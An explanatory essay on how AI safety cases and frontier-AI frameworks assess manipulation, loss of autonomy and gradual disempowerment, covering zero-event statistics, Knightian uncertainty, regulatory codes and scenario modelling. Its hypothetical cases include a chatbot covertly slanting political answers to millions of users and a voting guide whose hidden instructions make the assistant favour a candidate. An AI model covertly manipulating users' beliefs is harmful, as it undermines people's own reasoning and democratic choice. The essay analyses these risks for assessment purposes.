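# How AI safety cases assess harms that have no reliable probability

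## Harms that lack a usable probability, and why

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea comes from engineering, and six UK industries present their safety evidence this way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for advanced AI, in which the developer writes the case and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, judges it. The case covers a particular setting, including its users, online services and infrastructure, and a set period called the deployment window. The developer has to show that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe within that window stays under an acceptable threshold, which the paper illustrates with 0.1%.

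A threshold like that is only useful if somebody can estimate the probability. A chatbot could shift its users' politics without their noticing, or lead them to consult it on every decision, and never cause anything that looks like an accident. Clymer and colleagues restrict their definition to catastrophes, meaning large-scale devastation such as thousands of deaths, and note that others might apply the term to risks "not well described as catastrophic events". Manipulation, loss of personal autonomy and gradual disempowerment all fit that description. They could be very bad, but it is hard to identify the moment they happen.

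### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, analysing how likely and how severe they are, and judging whether they are acceptable. A common approach to the analysis comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), whose main examples were nuclear power plants. In this approach, a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible mishap is described by a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability, and a measure of the damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets.

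The popular shorthand "risk is probability times consequence" loses information by multiplying the two. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harming a million people and a certainty of harming 100 people both give 100 expected victims, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. One of its criticisms is that publicly available risk estimates mostly measure what models can do. A capability is a source of risk, but measuring it doesn't give the likelihood of harm or the damage that would result. For example, if a test shows that a model can write very persuasive political messages, we still don't know how many people will ask for such messages, who will read them, or whether any reader will change their vote. The capability score is one input to the estimate of *p*,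 and the other inputs have to come from elsewhere.

### What counting can establish

The best source of a probability is frequency data, a count of how often a harm has occurred among a known number of opportunities. The count can be informative even when it is zero.

Consider an invented chatbot, the example assistant, with 10 million users who hold 50 million conversations a week. Before release, its developer runs a trial with 3,000 people, and none of them suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, and the users are independent of one another, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/3,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. (The "95%" means that a higher rate would have produced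 at least one victim in more than 95% of such trials.)

Under the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. The rule holds well for *n* above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations. They argued that a complication absent from one series of patients can still occur in the next.

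At the 0.1% limit, 10,000 of 10 million users would suffer serious harm, and a trial with no such cases cannot rule that out. To lower that limit to 100 people, the developer would need 300,000 test users with no cases of serious harm. The true figure may be far lower than 10,000, which is not a forecast because 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit and not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level that each one started with.

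The calculation also requires independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook. Surgical deaths come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. A chatbot's influence on its users may violate all three, because users talk to one another, influence comes in degrees, and the rate can change with a software update, an election campaign, or how many months a person has used the product. A three-week trial with no victims is weak evidence about a harm that takes a year to develop.

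### Three harms and what makes them hard to count

Harmful manipulation is influence that changes beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to explain a local vote on rent control. The reply omits the strongest arguments for one side and ends by falsely suggesting that most of the neighbours have already made up their minds, but everything else in it is accurate. The user votes accordingly and remembers having looked into the question.

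A person loses autonomy when their beliefs, judgements and decisions become less their own. For example, someone might start by asking a chatbot to compare two job offers and, a year later, be asking it what to say to a sister, whether to see a doctor and whether to end a relationship. The advice may be good every time, but this person has stopped forming a view before asking and finds it difficult to do so when the chatbot is unavailable.

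Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which developed the concept, illustrates it with wages. Pay for human labour has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and companies make what people want mostly because people have that income to spend. If AI does the work instead, the share could drift towards zero while GDP grows quickly. People could then become richer in absolute terms while losing their influence over what the economy produces.

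A missing track record, the usual explanation, only partly explains why nobody has a good probability for these three AI harms. Gradual disempowerment in the fullest sense has no precedent, since every state and economy so far has depended on human workers. Touzet and colleagues also name the lack of historical data as one source of uncertainty about AI in general. But a missing record is less of a barrier than it sounds. When Kaplan and Garrick faced the same complaint about reactor accidents that nobody had yet seen, they replied that each year of operation without such an accident is itself evidence, which an analyst can include in a calculation. That works for reactors because people would have noticed the accident. It is doubtful that people would notice the three AI harms, for several separate reasons.

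One reason some harms lack a usable probability is that there is no agreed definition of the event. Suppose a user argues about immigration with a chatbot in forty conversations and ends up with a different opinion. This could be counted as one case of manipulation, as forty, or as an ordinary change of mind. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, observes that one could divide the harm from disinformation into the part spread on Monday and the part spread on Tuesday, and that the sensible division depends on what is natural and useful for the purpose. That approach is reasonable for describing harms but awkward for counting them, because the count depends on the unit chosen.

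Some harms also accumulate without any single event to count. Bales distinguishes accidents from systemic harms, which arise from the actions of many agents and involve diffuse changes in the world, with no single culprit or acute moment. The year of small requests for advice is a small-scale example, since an auditor could read every conversation and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Another difficulty is that these harms have causes other than AI. Television, friends and social media also influence people's politics, and people were handing decisions to horoscopes and financial advisers long before chatbots. An assessor therefore needs to know what would have happened without the system. Clymer and colleagues build this comparison into their definition, under which an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without that system's direct involvement.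 The test works for a weapon that one model helped to build. But if twenty competing chatbots together displaced human judgement from public life, under this definition none of them would have caused the harm, because the users of any one that disappeared would move to the other nineteen.

People may also disagree about whether the outcome is a harm at all. If someone lets a chatbot plan their meals, manage their savings and choose their holidays, some people may see a loss of autonomy, while others may see only fewer chores. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what a good life involves.

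Finally, the victims may not notice. Covert influence mostly fails when the target spots it, so the successful cases are the least likely to appear in complaints. Suppose the trial with 3,000 users relied on people reporting harm, and only one victim in a hundred would realise that anything had happened. Zero reports would then limit the rate of *reported* harm to 0.1%, but the actual rate could still be 10%, or one million of the assistant's 10 million users. The one in a hundred is itself a guess, because nobody can work out from reports alone what fraction of victims notice.

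The obstacles do not apply equally to each harm:

| Obstacle | Manipulation | Loss of autonomy | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past events | Partly: experiments can produce cases, but ordinary use leaves no reliable count | Partly: people have long relied on advisers and tools, but not on one adviser for everything | Fully |
| No agreed definition | Yes: the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear | Yes: the line between taking advice and giving up a decision is unclear | Yes: no agreed level of influence counts as too little |
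| Slow accumulation | Sometimes: one conversation may be enough | Yes | Yes |
| Shared causes | Yes: media, advertising, other people | Yes: search engines, navigation apps, human advisers | Yes, and most severely: many companies and governments contribute |
| Dispute over whether it is a harm | Limited: mainly where the result benefits the person | Yes, and most severely | Partly: few defend the end point, many would welcome the early stages |
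| Victims may not notice | Yes, and most severely | Often: noticing takes the judgement that has weakened | Yes: rising prosperity could hide it |

Manipulation looks the easiest of the three harms to estimate. The main difficulty is observing it, and an experimenter who controls the chatbot's behavior and has a comparison group can overcome much of this. To estimate loss of autonomy, someone must first decide which kinds of reliance are bad. Gradual disempowerment is harder still, because there is no second, unaffected world economy to compare ours with.

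### Is any harm beyond probability?

The economist Frank Knight made the classic case against putting a probability on such things. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three situations. With a fair die, anyone can calculate the chance of a six from the die's shape. With house fires, an insurer cannot calculate the chance from first principles but can count fires among many similar houses, and so turn unpredictable losses into a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other to be usefully grouped with them. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, and a view on how likely that estimate is to be right. That view looks like a probability because it can be written as a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat the fraction as an objective chance. He used "risk"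 for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, and his terms are still in use.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less absolute than its reputation suggests. He conceded that the difference is one of degree, that nothing is entirely unique, and that people can always form a class of similar cases if they define "similar" loosely enough. He also noticed that one can group judgements by the person who makes them and ask how often that person has been right before.

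Ramsey (1931), by contrast, proposed a betting account of probability in *Truth and probability*, an essay written in 1926. It measures a person's degree of belief by the odds at which the person would accept a bet. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of an urn that holds 100 marbles, 30 red and 70 yellow. A reasonable gambler should pay up to 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if the next marble is yellow, and the ratio of the price to the payout, 0.7, is the gambler's probability. One can use the same method to ask the gambler to price a ticket on an election, a war or an AI disaster.

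The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that prices of this kind should obey the laws of probability because a person whose prices break them is open to a guaranteed loss. Someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket on no rain spends 1.20 and gets back exactly 1, whether or not it rains. The American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result in 1954 from a set of rules for consistent preference. Anyone who follows the rules chooses as if they had assigned a probability to every event and were maximising expected benefit. If that is right, Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty does not arise for a rational person.

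Kaplan and Garrick favored using probability even when data are scarce, for practical reasons. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of confidence, and connected the two with a lottery. If you draw one coupon from a basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000, your confidence that its number will be 632 or lower is what "probability 0.632" means. You can use the same scale for something that will happen only once. They answered the objection that there is too little data to use probability by saying that with too little data "there is nothing else one can do" but use it.

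The best-known counterexample involves another urn. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's rules. In the standard version, the urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and most would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of drawing each color, the first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which means *b* > *r*, so no set of probabilities satisfies both. People seem to be avoiding whichever bet has unknown odds, and many, including Savage, have stood by their choices after somebody explained the inconsistency.

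How much this proves is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an alternative reading by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people are applying a suspicion that is sensible in real life, that whoever offers a bet with hidden odds has rigged it. Some experiments also find the pattern less often than its fame suggests. Even on Ellsberg's reading, the people in the example could state a probability for blue if pressed. But they refuse to treat a well-founded one third and a made-up one third as interchangeable, which seems like a good instinct for a safety assessor.

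Imprecise probability is an attempt to accommodate that instinct while keeping the mathematics. It represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities instead of one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article compares to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. For the 90-marble urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, while their opinions on blue range from 0 to 2/3. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. The article argues that precise numbers often suggest knowledge that nobody has. Someone who puts the chance of four degrees of global warming by 2080 at 0.75, for example, may have no reason to prefer that number to 0.75001. In a 1921 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that anyone could give a numerical value to the probability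 of every argument. The drawback of imprecise probability is that the range may be too wide to guide a decision. "Between 0 and 10,000 victims" is a fair report of the 3,000-person trial, but it is little help to a developer who must soon decide whether to release the product.

Under any of these positions, an assessor can still produce a number, as Knight's manufacturer does, provided the event is clearly defined. A bet on "serious loss of autonomy", for example, cannot be settled until somebody says what would count as losing it. What matters then is how well the number is supported.

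The 3,000-person trial shows how much an estimate can depend on that. One assessor starts by treating every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the 3,000 unharmed users with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. This gives an expected rate of 1 in 3,002, or about 3,300 victims among 10 million users. A second assessor does the same but adds 100,000 users of an earlier chatbot, none of whom is known to have been harmed, and gets 1 in 103,002, or about 97 victims. Both calculations are correct. They differ by a factor of 34 because only the second assessor judges the earlier chatbot and its users similar enough to count, which is the kind of grouping that worried Knight. The assessors disagree about what the relevant information is, so their estimates can differ even if Kaplan and Garrick were right that two rational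 people with the same information must reach the same probability.

### Three harms for the example assistant

Suppose the developer of the example assistant wants to release a new version for one year and must first assess three harms.

The first is covert political influence, in which the assistant changes what users believe about a party, a candidate or a policy by means they do not notice and would object to if they did. If this happened in one conversation out of every 100,000, a trial with 3,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. At 50 million conversations a week, it would happen 500 times a week.

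Another harm without a usable probability is that users hand over personal decisions about work, money, health and relationships, and become less able to make them alone. The developer can see from its logs how often people ask for such advice, but not whether they weighed the answer or just obeyed it, or what they would have done without the assistant.

The last harm is the assistant's contribution to gradual disempowerment, for which even the scenario column of the triplet is hard to fill in. The new version might take over some tasks from office workers, draft some of the letters that citizens send to their representatives, and help officials answer them. Each change is small and possibly welcome. The developer has to say how much the product adds to a process that also involves its competitors, its customers and several governments, and that would run for much longer than the year under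 assessment.

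## Which of these harms laws and company frameworks cover

Before estimating anything, the developer of the example assistant has to decide which of the three harms to assess. Outside rules partly settle this. They may require a company to assess a particular harm, or only to consider whether it should, and the company's own safety policy may go further or leave the harm out. As of late 2026, assessments usually cover manipulation, though often in a weakened form. In most cases, they cover loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment only if the company chooses to include them.

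### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how these developers can show that they are meeting those duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law. Companies that sign it report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models.

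Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by "targeting" large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition is broader than the usual idea of manipulation because it includes persuasion, which can work by giving people good arguments. But it may also be narrower, because "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody is pursuing an aim.

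Suppose the example assistant gives 10 million people slanted answers about rent control because of some quirk in its training. Nobody at the company wanted this, and no user asked for it. It is debatable whether this counts as strategic distortion. The Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk, and signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both points favor including the slanted answers, but a company that wanted to leave them out could argue that the distortion isn't strategic because nobody intended it.

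The Code covers the other two harms only if a signatory identifies them as systemic risks. Each signatory must list further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic. It must consider the Code's examples, which include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power, but it doesn't have to conclude that its model poses any of them.

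Neither loss of autonomy nor gradual disempowerment is on the list of examples. The nearest entry to loss of autonomy is public mental health, but someone who can no longer decide anything without asking a chatbot may still be happy. Gradual disempowerment overlaps with economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. But power is concentrated when some people gain it at the expense of others, and gradual disempowerment could leave nearly everyone with less. The mandatory "loss of control" category doesn't cover gradual disempowerment either. It concerns people becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, and an economy could gradually stop serving human needs even if every model in it followed its instructions.

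A systemic risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that loss of autonomy has little to do with advanced capabilities, because people can come to depend on a mediocre chatbot if it is pleasant and always available. One reply is that people hand over more decisions to a system that gives better advice. The remaining requirements, a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale, look easier to meet for a product with 10 million users.

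Slow harms are partly covered by the Code's precautionary principle, which applies to risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying risks, which matters for harms that depend on how many people use AI and for how much of their lives. However, the principle appears in the introductory recitals, not the numbered measures, so it is more useful for interpreting the duties than for adding to them.

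If the developer of the example assistant decides that loss of autonomy is not a systemic risk, it still has to describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks, so the regulator would at least have a description to question.

### What a qualitative estimate commits a company to

Once a risk is in the assessment, Measure 3.4 of the Code requires the company to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be qualitative, so a company can make one even for a harm that has no usable probability. Samwald and colleagues give as examples a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a combination such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros.

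The verbal versions commit a company to very little by themselves. Suppose the developer rates covert political influence as unlikely but high-impact, and a year later a university finds that the assistant has covertly moved 200,000 users towards one party. No one could tell whether the rating was wrong, because the developer never said what event it meant, over what period, or how unlikely "unlikely" was. If it had instead given a 1–5% chance of covertly shifting more than 100,000 users within a year, the finding would be strong evidence against its estimate.

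The duties surrounding the estimate are more substantial. The company must use state-of-the-art estimation methods, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and compare the risk with and without its safeguards. It must also hand over all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. It must then explain why the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

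For harms without a probability, the description of those conditions may be the most useful part of the file. A developer that can't say how likely covert influence is could still say that its argument fails if an audit finds slanted answers in more than 1 in 10,000 political conversations, which an auditor can check. The Code doesn't require anything this specific, though, and a company might try to satisfy it with "if significant new evidence emerges". Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

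The Code's system for reporting serious incidents is a worse fit for slow harms. A company must report an incident's start and end dates, or its best estimate of them, along with the victims and the chain of events. Serious harm to someone's mental health counts, and the company must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The system works for a suicide or a psychotic episode, but a company has no sensible date to enter for a user who has gradually stopped making their own decisions.

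### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a much stricter entry test. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria in the table below. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI tests its models for these capabilities before release. If a model crosses a set threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it.

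By "severe harm" OpenAI means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It has not published a criterion-by-criterion assessment of the three harms, so the answers here are a judgement and open to dispute:

| Criterion | Manipulation | Loss of autonomy | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Yes, for example through a war or a rejected vaccine | Weak: the path to dependence is clear, the path to mass death or huge losses is not | Yes, but long and disputed |
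| Measurable: capability tests closely track the potential for that harm | Partly: tests can measure persuasion, but the link to mass harm is loose | No: it depends on months of use more than on what a model can do | No: it depends on what whole economies do with the models |
| Severe: a plausible threat model reaches the bar | In extreme cases | Probably not | Yes in substance, but deaths and dollars may not show it |
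| Net new: not achievable with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, or by the same actor | Yes, if personal persuasion of millions becomes cheap | Arguably | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or impossible to put right | Usually neither, though some election results have permanent effects | Probably neither | Not instantaneous, but possibly irremediable |

The severity threshold excludes many of these harms. For the example assistant to cause $200 billion of damage through bad decisions by its 10 million users, each user would have to lose $20,000 on average. Someone who gets out of the habit of thinking for themselves may not lose any money. Gradual disempowerment could happen while GDP grows, so a measure of economic damage might show an improvement.

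The last criterion covers harms that are either fast or irreversible, so it excludes any harm that is both slow and reversible, no matter how many people it affects. A harm that takes thirty years can still qualify if nobody can undo it. Gradual disempowerment might meet this criterion, since people who had lost their influence over the state and the economy would have few means of getting it back. Gradual disempowerment fails mainly on measurability.

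Requiring measurability is reasonable because the scheme works by testing a model, comparing the result with a threshold and adding safeguards if the model crosses it. Without a test that tracks the harm, the company has nothing to compare with the threshold and could spend a lot of effort producing meaningless scores. OpenAI also defends its high bar for severity as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. But the measurability requirement can keep a harm unmeasured, because a company has less reason to develop tests for a harm it doesn't track.

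### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, stating that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without specifying which criteria they failed. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for tracing where content comes from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, said the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

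People outside OpenAI disagreed about the downgrade. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release, and less clearly defined than the risk of somebody building a chemical or biological weapon.

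In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He cited OpenAI's own earlier definition of "Critical" persuasion, the level at which a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. It's hard to see how such a model would fail the severity test, since it could be talking to soldiers, bank staff or power station operators. Removing persuasion from the framework makes more sense as a judgement about the milder persuasion of 2025 than about the whole category, and a framework for future models is supposed to deal with the extreme cases.

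The framework also has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these. When it revised the framework, it moved nuclear and radiological risks onto this list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. A risk can therefore be on the list even if it is difficult to measure. OpenAI could have put persuasion there too, but instead said it would continue to study the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, outside the framework's system of thresholds and safeguards.

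In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave reasons including a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

### Manipulation in the compliance documents

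Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies in May 2026 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document meant to satisfy both the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The new document covers the same four categories that the Code makes mandatory. Its description of harmful manipulation focuses on coordinated campaigns such as influence operations and election interference. It therefore applies much better to a propagandist who uses the model as a tool than to an assistant that slants its answers to ordinary users.

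OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, but for manipulation it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It gives each of the first three categories a table with three tiers of capability, while manipulation has only a short paragraph calling the approach exploratory. OpenAI defines tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them "exploratory" too.

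OpenAI's statement about which risks it currently estimates is hard to reconcile with Measure 3.4, which requires an estimate for every identified risk but would accept a single word, such as "moderate". The published framework is only a summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may contain more, but the statement doesn't seem to be a result of the shortening. However, admitting that it has no method for estimating the other risks is more informative than writing "moderate" without any basis.

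OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because their success depends on fake accounts, audiences and social media platforms that a laboratory test doesn't include. It is less convincing for the rent control example, where the model itself is the source of the slant. There is no suspicious account to find, and millions of people may read the answers before anyone notices.

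California's law covers slow harms even less. It deals with catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's framework reflects this by including risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident condition excludes slow harms even though $1 billion is a far lower threshold than hundreds of billions. If the assistant's 10 million users each lost $100 by making slightly worse decisions, their losses would total $1 billion but would not arise from a single incident. A developer subject only to this law could probably leave out loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment. At most, it would have to consider manipulation that led to one identifiable disaster.

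Anthropic also splits its coverage between two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is the company's own policy on catastrophic risks. In its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes the policy's thresholds as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Manipulation appears instead in the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. At both companies, the documents that cover manipulation are the ones written with regulation in mind.

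### Google's exploratory threshold

Google's main safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced this addition in September 2025, building on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The current wording is from version 3.1, dated April 2026.

The policy relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in certain high-stakes situations. These changes must also add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

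It isn't clear from the wording how this applies to small effects on large numbers of people. If the example assistant changed the vote of one user in 200, it would change 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The other users would vote as they would have anyway. Whether this counts as a substantial change depends on whether one looks at the typical user or at the election.

Google labels the threshold "exploratory". It says research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that both the threshold and its assessment of the risk may change substantially. It also argues against security measures that would greatly hold back innovation, because these harms happen more slowly and society may be able to defend itself. That is sensible if people use the extra time to respond, but they may not know that covert influence is happening.

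The threshold belongs to the section on misuse, which concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Loss of autonomy and gradual disempowerment usually involve no such person. The part of the framework closest to gradual disempowerment covers the possibility that AI which speeds up AI research could reduce society's ability to manage the risks. Google says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk, and has other policies for less severe ones.

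Google requires a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level. Its "early warning evaluations" are meant to raise an alert while the model is still some distance below that threshold. If the model reaches it, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and support that assessment with a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve the result before external release. If the model stays below, Google deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. CBRN and misalignment risks, but not manipulation, also have a lower "tracked" level that triggers a risk assessment without a safety case.

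Exempting weak models from a full safety case saves a lot of work, and little is lost when a model plainly can't help anyone build a weapon. For manipulation, the difficult part is showing that the model is below the threshold, which requires inferring what will happen to 10 million users over a year from a result on a few thousand test subjects. Under Google's rule, a developer that accepts this inference and concludes that its model is below the threshold never has to defend that inference in a safety case.

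## Building scenarios and putting numbers on their steps

Once the developer of the example assistant knows which harms to assess, it has to describe how each could happen. "The assistant might influence an election" is too vague to estimate or even disagree with. A scenario breaks the harm into a sequence of steps that people can argue about.

Touzet and colleagues list what a well-formed scenario contains: the source of the danger, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order (including what people do), the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing an actor, a target and a type of attack. Most of the people behind both papers work at SaferAI, which develops risk management methods for AI.

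In one possible scenario for covert political influence, the actor is a campaign group. Its route is a free voting guide built on the assistant, with hidden instructions to favour one candidate. The people affected are undecided voters in a close regional election. The developer's monitoring misses the instructions, no journalist compares the guide's answers with the candidates' real positions, and a few thousand users change their vote. The harm is that the candidate who would have lost takes office.

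This scenario is already more useful than the original worry, because a sceptic can object that few people use voting guides, or that rival campaigns would test this one within days. But it covers only one of many ways the harm could happen. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of actor, target and attack, and discard most by asking which are plausible and which have happened before. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios, but consider it tolerable when looking only 12 months ahead. Someone assessing chatbot influence has much less history to draw on.

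### Working forwards, backwards or without numbers

An event tree starts from a cause and works forwards. Here the cause is the campaign group's hidden instructions, and the first branch is whether monitoring flags them. If it does, the developer shuts the guide down. If it doesn't, the next branches are whether anybody exposes the guide before polling day, and then whether the guide moves more votes than the winning margin. Each path ends in a different outcome. On one path, thousands of people vote based on false information and the same candidate still wins, a harm the original scenario left out.

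A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. As Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, it can give the probability or frequency of a failure and the smallest combinations of component failures that would cause it. The election result changes only if the assistant gives slanted answers, nobody corrects them in time, and the margin is small enough for them to matter, so an "AND gate" joins these three conditions. Hidden instructions, tampering with the training data, or an accidental quirk of training could each be enough to cause the slanted answers, so an "OR gate" joins these causes.

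At an AND gate, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, estimating each on the assumption that the previous ones hold. At an OR gate with independent causes, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that each cause is absent and subtracts the result from 1. If the three sources of slant had yearly probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.15.

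Working backwards revealed the accidental quirk, which a search that starts with possible attackers would miss. Every route to the harm in the tree also passes through the failure to correct the answers in time, so better auditing of political answers would help against all three sources. The developer can learn this before estimating any probabilities. Engineers often use both kinds of tree, sometimes in a "bow-tie" diagram with the causes of a central event on the left and its consequences on the right.

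Exploratory scenarios have no numbers, and writing one does not show that it is likely. They suit cases where nobody knows what the steps are, such as the assistant's contribution to gradual disempowerment. The developer might imagine a ministry that uses the assistant to answer letters from citizens, while citizens increasingly use it to write them. After some years, the ministry has lost most of the staff who used to read the letters, and ministers learn what the public wants from automated summaries. The developer can use this story to decide what to monitor, such as how often officials change the assistant's draft replies. Writing several different stories also lets the developer look for precautions that would help in all of them.

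### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues combine scenarios with numbers in a six-step method, published in December 2025:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios to represent the risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate them for a world in which the attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmark scores.
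5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

The underlying equation is

risk = frequency of starting events × probability that the whole sequence follows × harm if it does.

For misuse, the frequency is the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. If 20 campaign groups each try three times a year to swing an election through the assistant, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, that gives 0.06 changed elections a year, or about one every 17 years. The last term in the equation, the severity of the harm, is harder to fill in. SaferAI measures harm from cyberattacks in dollars, but it's unclear what number to use for a region governed by a party that would otherwise have lost.

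The baseline in the third step matters because campaign groups could already mislead voters with leaflets and fake accounts. If they would have changed 0.05 elections a year without the assistant, the assistant is responsible for only 0.01 of the 0.06.

The method uses Monte Carlo simulation for the final step. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how the uncertainties combine.

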